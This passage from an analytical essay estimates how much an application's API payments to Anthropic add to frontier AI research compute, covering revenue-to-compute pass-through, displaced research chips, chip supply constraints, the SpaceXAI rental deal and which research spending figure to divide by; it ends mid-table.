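Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so most of the chips it used in the third quarter of 2026 were ordered in the first nine months of 2025. Its revenue was $2.5 billion over those nine months and $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, an increase no one could have matched with chips at short notice. Parekh's figures show the same delay. In the second quarter, revenue was nearly 15 times what it had been a year earlier, while compute costs were four times as high.

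A dollar that Anthropic keeps in November 2026 can enlarge a contract signed that month, and the chips will arrive between November 2027 and May 2028. The dollar can't affect a model that Anthropic trains before those chips arrive, at least not through long contracts.

Short-term compute is available sooner but costs more. If, for illustration, short-term chips cost twice as much as contracted ones, 80 cents spent on them buys only as much compute as 40 cents spent on a long contract, so an estimate should use a pass-through of 0.4. Anthropic already rents such chips, so some of the money from a 2026 bill may become compute within months.

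Anthropic can also respond quickly by keeping or cancelling contracts it already has. But about 80% of the $518 billion in the earlier draft was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to CNA, so Anthropic can't cut most of this spending. The largest exception is its deal with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, or $37 billion a year. Either side can end it on 90 days' notice once the initial periods finish in January and March 2027, so revenue over the winter could affect whether Anthropic keeps this capacity. But if compute is as scarce as Anthropic says, it will keep the chips regardless of how much one application spends.

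### What an extra request displaces

Anthropic runs all its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and does not disclose how it divides them among customers, training and experiments. When an application sends one more request, the chips that process it have to come from somewhere. There are four possibilities for a dollar's worth of requests bought directly from Anthropic, with serving costs at 15 cents per dollar:

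| What happens | Extra cash for the developer | Research compute lost now |
|---|---|---|
| Idle chips do the work | $1.00 | None |
| Another customer goes without | About zero | None |
| Research goes without | $1.00 | 15 cents' worth |
| The developer rents short-term chips | $1.00 minus the rent | None |

Idle chips are unlikely to serve much of the API use. Some chips may be idle at night or at weekends, when customers send fewer requests, but a company that wants more research compute has good reason to run experiments on them.

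If Anthropic serves one customer by turning away another, its revenue barely changes, and the customer it turned away may spend the money at OpenAI instead. The counterfactual share already accounts for this, so an estimate that has lowered the share for this reason should not also subtract research compute.

Anthropic's accounts are weak evidence about which of these happened when demand surged. Serving customers made up at most 44% of its compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later, while spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold, from at least $1.2 billion to at least $5.9 billion. If Anthropic had met every request by taking chips away from research, the serving share would probably have risen. But more efficient models also let each chip serve more customers, so the fall in that share doesn't prove that Anthropic made customers wait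 to protect its research.

The averages also can't show what happens in a particular week. Anthropic may delay smaller experiments to protect a large training run, or buy more short-term chips when requests pile up. An outsider's estimate has to allow for a mix of the two.

### The arithmetic when research gives way

If all the chips for the extra requests come from research, Anthropic has the whole dollar in cash, because it pays for those chips anyway, and research loses chips that cost 15 cents. Starting from the 85 cents left after serving costs would count the cost of those chips twice.

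Until new capacity arrives, the application's only effect on AI progress is to take compute away from research. A $10 million bill takes away $1.5 million of compute, which delays progress by about 19 minutes, assuming the $30 billion of frontier research compute and the fourfold yearly growth from the first worked example. Any milestone that developers reach before the new chips come online arrives that much later.

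Later, the $10 million can pay for new chips. How many of them go to research depends on the pass-through and on the research share, which was at least 66% for Anthropic in the first half of 2026. At two-thirds, the result is as follows:

| Pass-through | Research compute gained later | Net change in research compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | –$1.5 million |
| 0.1 | $0.7 million | –$0.8 million |
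| 0.2 | $1.3 million | –$0.2 million |
| 0.5 | $3.3 million | +$1.8 million |
| 1 | $6.7 million | +$5.2 million |
| 1.5 | $10.0 million | +$8.5 million |

The net change turns positive at a pass-through of about 0.23, which is 0.15 divided by the two-thirds share of new chips that goes to research. If all the new chips went to research, the break-even point would be 0.15. With the two-thirds share and a reseller that takes 16 cents of the dollar, it would be about 0.27.

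These figures assume that a chip is as useful for research in 2028 as in 2026. Early compute may be worth more, because an experiment that Anthropic runs now can improve later ones, and that would raise the break-even point. But newer chips do more work per dollar, which would lower it. The break-even point halves to about 0.11 if only half of the serving compute comes from research, and doubles to about 0.45 if the new chips cost twice as much as the old ones.

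The counterfactual share doesn't affect the break-even point. If half of the application's customers would have sent the same requests to Anthropic anyway, the application takes half as much compute from research and brings in half as much new revenue.

The two-line formula, which subtracts the serving cost from the cash, gives nearly the same answer as the table when pass-through is high. For a $10 million bill at a pass-through of one, the formula gives $5.7 million of extra research compute and the table gives $5.2 million. When pass-through is as low as 0.2, the formula gets the sign wrong, giving a gain of $1.1 million where the table gives a loss of $0.2 million. An estimate for a developer that is short of compute should therefore subtract the displaced chips directly from research compute, unless there is good reason to think pass-through is near one.

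### How a dollar could lead to more than a dollar of compute

The analysis above counts each dollar only as cash. Developers and their investors also use revenue to judge how much people will pay for AI, and higher revenue may lead both to spend more.

Anthropic has to decide in 2026 how many chips it will need in 2028, and this year's sales are among the best evidence it has of future demand. Suppose it plans to spend 50 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue it expects next year, close to the 48 cents it spent in the second quarter of 2026. If it expects revenue to triple, an extra dollar of sales this year raises next year's revenue forecast by $3 and planned compute spending by $1.50. If it expects revenue to grow by half, planned compute spending rises by 75 cents. Anthropic's actual planning rule is not public, so this example only shows how an extra dollar of sales could lead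 to more than a dollar of compute spending.

A customer spending $10 million supplies about 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate, which is too little for a planner to notice. Anthropic signs contracts worth billions, so most such customers don't change any contract. But if a little more revenue occasionally leads Anthropic to sign a $10 billion contract it would otherwise have declined, the average response per dollar can be the same as if Anthropic bought slightly more compute for each customer. An estimate of pass-through therefore has to average over the many cases where nothing changes and the few where a large contract does.

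A developer's revenue can also help it raise money from investors. Anthropic sold shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). That is about $22 for each dollar of annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic expected to receive $104.8 billion, or 7% of the valuation, which is about $1.55 of new capital for each dollar of annual revenue. This is slightly above the top of the range that Dickens derived from his assumptions.

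The $1.55 is an average, so it doesn't show what one more dollar of revenue would have added. The price investors were willing to pay did follow revenue to some extent. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October, then lowered their estimates to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances and showed that growth had slowed. The revenue they had expected isn't public, so we can't calculate how much each dollar of missing revenue lowered their estimates. The estimates then fell to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after a drop in technology shares that was unrelated to Anthropic's sales.

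More capital leads to more compute only if the company spends it. Financing brought Anthropic $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026, and at the end of June the company still held nearly all the money it had ever raised. Much of it had arrived only months earlier, and Anthropic may have raised it to reassure suppliers who sign long contracts. Even so, the case for counting the investment that an application's API spending attracts, as well as the spending itself, is stronger for OpenAI, which was still looking for money. According to The Paypers, OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue had reached $50 billion and would be $70 billion by the end of 2026, and extra sales support that pitch.

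Revenue also affects what Anthropic pays to borrow. Under a March 2026 deal, it can pay some of its lease bills by issuing up to $42 billion of notes to Broadcom, which can convert them into shares. The interest rate is 9%, rising to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. On the full $42 billion, the difference is about $1.7 billion a year. A customer's payment could help Anthropic avoid the higher rate, but the chance is negligible if its revenue is far above the required level, which isn't public.

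### A range for pass-through

The growth in Anthropic's commitments and revenue gives a rough upper limit on how much compute it buys with each new dollar of revenue. Its minimum purchase commitments rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion in the November filing, according to Hindustan Times. Over the same months its annual revenue rate rose from about $9 billion to $68 billion, so it made $4.40 of new commitments for each new dollar of annual revenue. The biggest of these contracts run for about seven to ten years. Spread over that period, the new commitments come to 44 to 63 cents of compute a year for each new dollar of annual revenue.

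The Broadcom leases, which come on top of these commitments, are worth $161.2 billion over five years. If Anthropic signed all of them in the same period, they add about 55 cents of compute a year for each new dollar of annual revenue, which brings the total to between $1.00 and $1.20. Pass-through applies to the part of revenue the developer keeps, so dividing by a kept share of 0.7 gives $1.40 to $1.70 per dollar kept.

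This figure almost certainly overstates the effect of revenue. Anthropic announced $50 billion of infrastructure before its revenue surged, so it was expecting growth as well as responding to it. Better models also raised both revenue and compute commitments, because they brought in customers and gave Anthropic a reason to buy more chips. Anthropic would have made some of these commitments because of the models alone, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

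For each dollar that Anthropic keeps in late 2026, $0.10 to $1.50 of extra compute spending seems reasonable, with $0.50 as a central value. The low end describes a company that has plenty of cash and already buys all the chips it can get, but may need the money if growth stalls. The high end assumes that revenue caused nearly all the growth in compute contracts. The central value is a judgement, and someone who thinks Anthropic's planners follow revenue closely could defend $1. For OpenAI, which has a greater need for money, $0.50 to $1.50 would be reasonable, though the evidence is thinner.

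In the first worked example, a $100 million bill saved 1.26 hours, assuming a pass-through of 0.8. With the other steps unchanged, a pass-through of 0.1 saves about 9 minutes, 0.5 saves 47 minutes and 1.5 saves 2.4 hours. At the low end, serving customers could take enough chips from research to cause a net delay.

Nobody appears to have measured pass-through from revenue to compute for a frontier developer. Measuring it would require a change in revenue unrelated to the quality of the developer's models, and a count of the chips it ordered over the following year and a half. A large customer that went bankrupt for its own reasons would provide such a change, and a price war among resellers might too. Anthropic's quarterly reports as a listed company should make the chip orders easier to count, since they will show its revenue and compute commitments side by side.

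## Whether the extra compute is new or taken from another user

When a developer spends another million dollars on compute, either manufacturers make more chips than they otherwise would, or the developer gets chips that would have gone to a rival frontier developer or a company outside the frontier. The new share in the two-line formula combines these three cases in one number. The first worked example uses 0.5, a value chosen without evidence.

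### How supply responds to an extra order

The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%. If a 10% higher price brings 1% more chips to market, the elasticity is 0.1. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. If it is 1, a 10% higher price makes buyers purchase about 10% less.

Suppose a developer decides to buy 1,000 more chips. The order pushes the price up slightly, so manufacturers make some more and other buyers give up the rest:

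> Share new to the world = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + other buyers' demand elasticity)

With a demand elasticity of 1, about 90 of the 1,000 chips are additional if the supply elasticity is 0.1, and about 670 are if it is 2. Both supply figures are guesses, the first for a response within months and the second for a response over several years. The formula also assumes that price determines who gets the chips. If a supplier has already sold its output, an extra order joins a queue and delays someone else's, and almost none of the chips are additional.

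The supply of compute hardly changes within a few months. According to Epoch AI, factories make a chip's logic dies, which do the calculations, about 16 weeks before it ships and package it about 8 weeks before. Data-centre operators then take between a few weeks and three months to install it. Even if a factory accepts an order immediately, users wait four to seven months for the extra compute. New factories and power stations take years to build.

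### Memory, packaging and power

An AI chip combines logic dies with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed them data. Advanced packaging joins the two. A shortage of any of the three limits the number of finished chips.

Packaging was the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took nearly all the advanced packaging that TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, could supply. TSMC has since expanded, and techsoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* reports that the research firm TrendForce expected the shortfall to narrow from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year. Packaging supply responded to demand within about two years.

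Memory then became the main limit. In May 2026 all three makers (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the machines that print the circuits. Buyers rarely do this if they can get what they need by paying a higher price, so higher prices probably could not increase supply much before the new lines opened.

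The memory shortage also affects contracts for newly made chips. If memory output is fixed and Anthropic orders more of Google's TPUs, the memory in them would otherwise have gone into chips for another customer, so the order adds little to the world's compute.

Logic dies are easier to get. The four designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic capacity in 2024 and 2025, and phone and computer makers used much of the rest. An AI chip designer can outbid a phone maker for that capacity, so AI compute can grow even when total logic capacity can't. Getting capacity this way will become harder as newer AI chips, such as Nvidia's Rubin, move to the most advanced production lines.

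Power and buildings are the other constraint. At least 47 large US data-centre projects were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026, according to Parekh, who cites an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that only about 35% of the planned projects are credible. In June the US energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Anthropic has pledged to bring new generation online for its data centres. If it builds any, part of its power supply would be new rather than taken from other users.

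According to upcurious in *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel argues that packaging, buildings and power are easier to expand than the parts further down the supply chain. That fits the recent history of packaging. On this view, power limits growth more in 2026 and 2027 than in 2030.

A signed contract doesn't guarantee that the data center will be built either. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments depend on partners obtaining financing, facilities or permits, or carry termination rights, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). One commitment of $34.9 billion to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its site.

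### Rental prices in 2026

Rental prices show how scarce compute is. They had historically fallen by about 30% a year as chips improved, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. But from January to late October 2026, the price of renting Nvidia's H200 chip rose 160%, the newer B200 120% and the older H100 35%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which cites the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and price data from Ornn.

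A Russian report on the same data, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives 143% for the H200 and 54% for the H100. It also reports that H100 and B200 prices fell about 23% below their January levels in the first quarter, then rose from the spring onwards. Todd, by contrast, found a 30% rise in the four months to spring.

Reported rental prices also vary by source. In mid-October, the H100 averaged $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). An estimate should therefore use one price series throughout.

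The sources agree that prices rose over the year, even though the world's stock of AI compute had tripled in 2025. Demand was growing faster than suppliers could add chips. In such a market, a developer that rents more compute at short notice mostly takes it from other users and raises the price for rivals who also rent.

High rental prices encourage suppliers to expand if they can borrow. SpaceX raised $40 billion of debt in October to buy chips. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that lenders had almost stopped funding companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. Musk competes with those companies, so he has a reason to say this, but their shares also fell sharply that month, which is consistent with his claim. If many of them can't borrow, supply will grow more slowly than we would expect from rental prices alone.

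### How much room frontier developers have left

Even if the total supply of compute is fixed, frontier developers can get more by taking it from other users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) used about 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The frontier labs inside Google and Meta used roughly another 15%, for a total of 35% to 45%. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, open models that anyone can download, and other cloud customers' workloads.

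In Epoch AI's illustration, two leading developers together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it each year while the world's total triples. If the total starts at 100 units, the two go from 20 units to 80 in the first year. If their share had stayed at 20%, they would have reached 60, so a third of their growth came at the expense of other users.

This growth can't continue for long. At this pace, the two developers would hold 40% of the supply after two and a half years and about 80% after five, around 2031. If all five developers together started at 40% and grew at the same pace, they would use the whole supply in a little over three years. Epoch AI doesn't give a firm date, but it expects the leading developers to take a much larger share within a few years and discusses a possible slowdown in 2029.

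After that, frontier developers as a group can increase their compute only as fast as the industry makes chips. Quadrupling it every year would require spending on chips and data centres to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

The remaining compute isn't freely available even now. Cloud customers have reserved much of it under long contracts, and Anthropic told investors that it had sought more capacity than its big cloud partners were willing to provide. Todd's estimates suggest that frontier developers would often outbid other users when they compete for chips. He estimates that an H100 that rented for about $2 an hour could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. A true human-level AI worker might push the price of compute towards a typical office wage of $50 an hour, and users who earn less than that from a chip would have to give it up.

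### What SpaceXAI gave up

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that develops the Grok models. It first rented about 325,000 chips for $1.25 billion a month, and Google soon rented about 110,000 for $920 million a month, according to Fortune (2026). At 730 hours a month, Anthropic paid about $5.30 per chip-hour and Google about $11.50. Google's deal relies mostly on Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's newer data centre, which may explain part of the difference. Anthropic later enlarged its agreements, which are now capped at $120.5 billion.

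If SpaceXAI had no use for the chips, the contract added to the compute available for frontier AI. SpaceX told investors that renting them out earned money from idle capacity, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese news report. SpaceXAI had also struggled to use Colossus 1, its older site in Memphis, for Grok. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the site had slow connections to SpaceXAI's other sites and mismatched generations of chips. Anthropic uses the site to serve its customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, so the same chips may be more useful to Anthropic than to SpaceXAI.

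SpaceX gave a different account to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, writing that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for SpaceX's own models (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). SpaceX had a motive to say so, because it was arguing that it didn't depend on Anthropic. But Musk also said he had asked for a short contract because "we might need the compute back" (Stocktwits, *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*). SpaceXAI has since also rented out part of Colossus 2, where it was training Grok 5, so it isn't renting out only the chips it struggled to use.

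The size of the gain depends on what would have happened to the chips without the contract, and on whose compute the estimate counts:

| Use of the chips without Anthropic | New to Anthropic | New to all frontier developers | New to the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses them | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A customer outside the frontier rents them | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SpaceXAI or Google uses them | 1 | 0 | 0 |

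Suppose 20% of the chips would have stood idle, 40% would have gone to customers other than frontier developers, and SpaceXAI or Google would have used the other 40%. These percentages are invented, but they are consistent with the mixed evidence. All of the compute is then new to Anthropic, 60% is new to frontier developers as a group, and 20% is new to the world. Of the $3.1 billion that Anthropic will pay each month at full delivery, about $1.9 billion buys compute that frontier developers would not otherwise have had.

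This contract matters for small bills because Anthropic may spend extra money on it first. In the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX received about $5.03 billion from an unnamed customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, close to the $5.0 billion that Anthropic spent on short-term compute. Cape Fear Advisors notes the match but warns that neither company's filings connect the two sums. If they are the same payment, Anthropic bought its most expensive compute that quarter from SpaceX, a rival.

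Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) describes an unconfirmed note from a meeting with analysts suggesting that the contract would not last beyond the middle of 2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but expected Anthropic to keep it. If customers' payments lead Anthropic to keep chips that SpaceXAI would have used for Grok, those payments add nothing to the total compute used for frontier AI.

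The rent also helps SpaceXAI buy chips. SpaceX's AI division took in about $7.56 billion in the third quarter, according to Business Today's *SpaceX's AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*, and the company planned to have more than a million chips running by the end of 2026. The contract could therefore leave SpaceXAI with less compute this year and more in 2028, although the company has to buy its new chips in the same memory-limited market as everyone else.

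### Ranges for the new share

Nearly all the compute a company buys is new to that company, even if it was taken from another user. The share falls slightly below 1 because a large order can raise the price of the company's other short-term rentals. A range of 0.9 to 1 covers this effect.

The share of extra compute that is new to the world is between 0 and 0.2 when a developer rents it within months, because memory makers have sold out and installed chips already have users. For capacity that arrives several years after the order, a share of 0.3 to 0.8 is reasonable. The high end requires lenders, memory makers and power companies all to respond well.

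The share for all frontier developers builds on the world's share:

> Frontier new share = world new share + (1 − world new share) × part of the displaced compute that non-frontier users lose

If other users lose compute in proportion to what they have, Epoch AI's estimates can be used to calculate the share of the loss that falls on users outside the frontier developers. If the buyer has 8% of the world's compute and the five frontier developers, including the buyer, have 45%, the buyer's four rivals have 37 of the remaining 92 percentage points. The rivals then bear about 40% of the loss, and users outside the frontier bear the other 60%. That 60% could be too high, because rivals compete for the same new chips, or too low, because rich rivals are harder to outbid. A range of 40% to 75% allows for both.

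| Whose compute counts | Rented within months | Ordered several years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One company | 0.9 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| All frontier developers | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.95 |
| The world | 0 to 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.8 |

Most of the compute that a dollar buys in late 2026 will fall between these two cases, because it will arrive a year or more after the order but while memory is still scarce. With a world share of 0.3 and the 60% figure, the frontier share is 0.72, so 0.7 is a reasonable central value. The frontier share should fall towards the world share as frontier developers use up the compute that others now have.

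In the first worked example, the time saved rises from 1.26 hours to about 1.8 hours if the frontier share is 0.7 instead of 0.5. It is one hour at a share of 0.4 and 2.4 hours at 0.95.

The total can hide opposite effects on different companies. For a developer with a third of the frontier's research compute, a new share of 1 instead of 0.5 doubles the earlier gain from 3.8 hours to 7.6. If half of the compute its rivals lose would have gone to research, a frontier share of 0.7 delays them by 1.1 hours. If the developer leads, the next milestone could arrive up to 7.6 hours sooner, even though the frontier as a whole has gained only 1.8 hours' worth of compute.

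## How much compute goes to research and training, and what to divide by

So far, the worked example has divided an application's extra compute by $30 billion, an invented figure for what all frontier developers together spend on research compute in a year. A real figure is harder to get because most developers publish little about how much they spend on compute and less about what they use it for.

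### Where a developer's compute goes

Besides serving paying customers and free users, a developer's chips do several kinds of research work that outsiders rarely see.

Researchers with an idea for a better model usually train small models with and without it, then repeat the test at larger sizes to see whether the gain remains. Many ideas fail these tests, and developers also train whole models that they never release. They use more compute to run existing models, whose text and problem solutions become synthetic data for training the next model.

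Reinforcement learning also takes compute. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts, which is much the same work as serving customers.

The final training run includes pre-training, in which the model learns from large amounts of text, and the reinforcement learning applied to that model afterwards. Reinforcement learning that only tests a method counts as an experiment.

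Developers also use their own models internally, mostly to write code. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. That pace would multiply it about 4,000-fold in a year, so it can't last long, but internal use could soon take a noticeable share of the chips. API prices overstate the compute involved, since at Anthropic's serving costs in the first half of 2026, a dollar of use took about 15 cents of compute.

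Anthropic's accounts allow a rough division of its compute spending, which Tom's Hardware worked out from the prospectus:

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | 44% | 27% |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 5% | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 52% | 66% |
| Total spending | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

The research row is a minimum because Tom's Hardware subtracted the highest plausible cost of free access. But it also includes use of Claude by staff in areas such as sales or finance, which does little for the next model. Outsiders also can't tell how much of the row's total went to experiments and how much to final runs.

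Other companies divide their compute differently. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* gives figures for two Chinese developers that sold shares in January 2026. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $38 million on serving customers in the first three quarters of 2025, or 79% on research. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $9 million on serving customers in the first half of that year, or 95% on research. Both had little revenue, and a developer with few customers needs little compute to serve them.

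The same breakdown puts Anthropic's research share at about 60% for all of 2025, with $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for serving customers. Those figures come from press reports of the company's late-2025 projections. The 60% is only approximate, because the projections imply total expenses of $9.7 billion and the prospectus later showed $12.65 billion.

### How much of research compute goes into final runs

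The best-known figure for a frontier developer's spending on research compute is two years old. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, including about $500 million on final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research.

Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* to see whether other companies followed the same pattern. The two Chinese companies had disclosed their research compute and published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of the final runs separately.

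The method starts from the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a run needed. Dividing this by the number a chip actually performs in an hour gives chip-hours, and multiplying by the hourly rental price gives dollars. Chips never reach their peak speed in practice, so the method has to assume a utilization, the fraction of peak speed they achieve.

A run that took 10^25 FLOP on Nvidia H800 chips, which can perform up to 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP a second, would cost about $22 million at 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu's ranges are 15% to 35% for pre-training utilization and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, so the same run could cost from $12 million to $56 million. They drew 50,000 random combinations of values like these to get a range for each company.

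They also matched each company's spending to models released about three months later, since developers pay for a model's research before they release it. Their central estimates are:

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share in final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

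MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one model. Hailuo 02 accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated final-run spending, but its cost could be from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. This is a lower bound because the research spending still includes the work on Hailuo.

These are shares of spending, and final runs use chips more efficiently than experiments, which lose time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If experiments used chips half as efficiently as the final run (an invented ratio), a final run with 10% of the spending would perform about 18% of the calculations.

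Nobody has published a comparable figure for a frontier developer in 2026. Final runs could take a larger share now that developers do more reinforcement learning on the models they release, or a smaller one if experiments and internal use have grown faster. The best available guess is that final runs take a tenth, though anything from a twentieth to a fifth would be unsurprising.

### The tenfold error

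Suppose an application's payments had given OpenAI $5 million of extra research compute in 2024. That is 0.1% of the $5 billion, and it saves about six hours if compute grows fourfold a year. Dividing by the $500 million for final runs instead gives 1%, or more than two and a half days.

Dividing by the $500 million that OpenAI spent on final runs is an easy mistake to make, because news reports about the cost of a model usually mean its final run. It compares all of the extra money with a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research. If OpenAI had spread the $5 million as it spread its other research spending, about $500,000 would have gone to final runs, which is also 0.1% of the $500 million. So even someone who thinks that only final runs produce progress should get 0.1%, if they count only the money that reaches those runs.

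Dividing by the cost of a single model makes the error even larger, because the $500 million covers every final training run that led to a released model. If OpenAI had made four equally expensive runs that year, dividing by the cost of one would overstate the result about fortyfold.

### When a final run is the right denominator

The final run's compute is the right denominator when all the extra compute goes into that run. For example, if a developer has finished its experiments and can add 1% more chips at the start of a 90-day run, the run ends about 21 hours sooner, assuming it speeds up in proportion. API revenue rarely adds compute this way, because most of the chips it pays for arrive a year or more later, when the developer will have other experiments to run.

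The cost of the final training run is also the right denominator for questions about the size of a model. Some rules for AI developers apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and these thresholds usually refer to the final run. How much closer a payment brings a model to such a threshold can be estimated by dividing the money that goes to the final run by the cost of that run.

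The case is less clear for a developer that is catching up. It can learn from publications and rumours which methods work, or train its model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. If copying made experiments unnecessary, nearly all the developer's research compute would go into final runs, and the choice of denominator would hardly matter.

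The evidence for this is weak. Even MiniMax spent only 22.6% of its research compute on final runs, so dividing by those runs alone would overstate an effect more than fourfold. Z.ai, which is also behind the frontier, has almost the same share as OpenAI. And a developer that is catching up doesn't determine when anyone first reaches a given ability, so its runs don't belong in an estimate for the frontier.

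### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI, which published this finding in November, puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

Anthropic's growth has recently been faster than that average. Its compute spending was four times its year-earlier level in the second quarter, according to Hindustan Times, and 4.8 times in the third, according to The Tribune. Part of the acceleration comes from higher prices, since about half of third-quarter spending went to expensive short-term capacity. If that capacity cost twice as much as capacity under long contracts, the quarter's $9.9 billion bought what $7.4 billion would have bought at contract prices, and Anthropic's compute grew about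 3.6-fold.

OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI in both 2024 and 2025, and will likely spend about 60% as much in 2026.

The power that OpenAI's data centres could draw tripled each year in 2024 and 2025, but its compute grew about fourfold a year because newer chips do more calculations per watt. An estimate in dollars therefore needs the threefold growth in spending, while one that counts chips needs the fourfold growth in compute.

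An extra dollar of spending may also buy more or less compute than the average dollar. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute under long contracts and keeps the chips for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Extra money buys newer chips, and each year's chips have historically been about 30% more cost-effective than the last, so the extra dollar buys more compute than average. A dollar spent on short-term capacity buys less. These two effects partly cancel, and it is reasonable to ignore both unless we know which kind of compute the money bought.

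OpenAI's bill also seems to leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models to its own customers. Epoch AI thinks including them might add 25%, and at most 50%, to OpenAI's compute. Leaving them out affects comparisons of the two companies' total compute but not the research figure, because those chips serve customers.

### A denominator for 2026

Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute from January to September, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). The full-year total would be about $29 billion if the fourth quarter matches the third, or $33 billion if quarterly spending rises by another $4.3 billion, as it did between the second and third quarters. A rise is likely because Anthropic's Microsoft contract starts in November and SpaceXAI is due to deliver its full capacity in December. If the total is about $31 billion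 and two-thirds goes to research, Anthropic's research compute is about $20 billion.

OpenAI has not published what share of its 2026 compute goes to research. Its many free users probably use a larger share than Anthropic's do, so half is a reasonable guess for research, which gives $25 billion.

The other three developers are harder to estimate, because Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to companies that use most of their chips for other things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* points out that a lab can use only the chips its parent assigns to it. Neither Google nor Meta publishes what its lab spends on compute, so the estimate has to start from chips.

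Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. It guesses that DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's roughly 4 million at the end of 2025, or about 1.8 million. Half of Meta's working chips comes to about 900,000. SpaceXAI had 600,000 to 700,000 but has since rented about 300,000 to Anthropic, which leaves about 350,000. Anthropic's compute bill already includes the rented chips.

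OpenAI's figures give a rate for converting chips into dollars. It ended 2025 with about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and planned to spend $50 billion in 2026, or about $29,000 per H100-equivalent it started the year with. That rate also covers the chips it adds during the year. The same rate gives $29 billion for Anthropic, which had at least a million H100-equivalents, and this is close to the figure from its accounts. The other three probably grow more slowly. If their compute grows threefold, like the world's total, they would use about 16% less over the year for each chip they started with, so the estimate uses $25,000 for them.

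The table assumes that all the developers except Anthropic use half of their compute for research.

| Developer | All compute, 2026 | Research compute, 2026 | Range for research | Source of the estimate |
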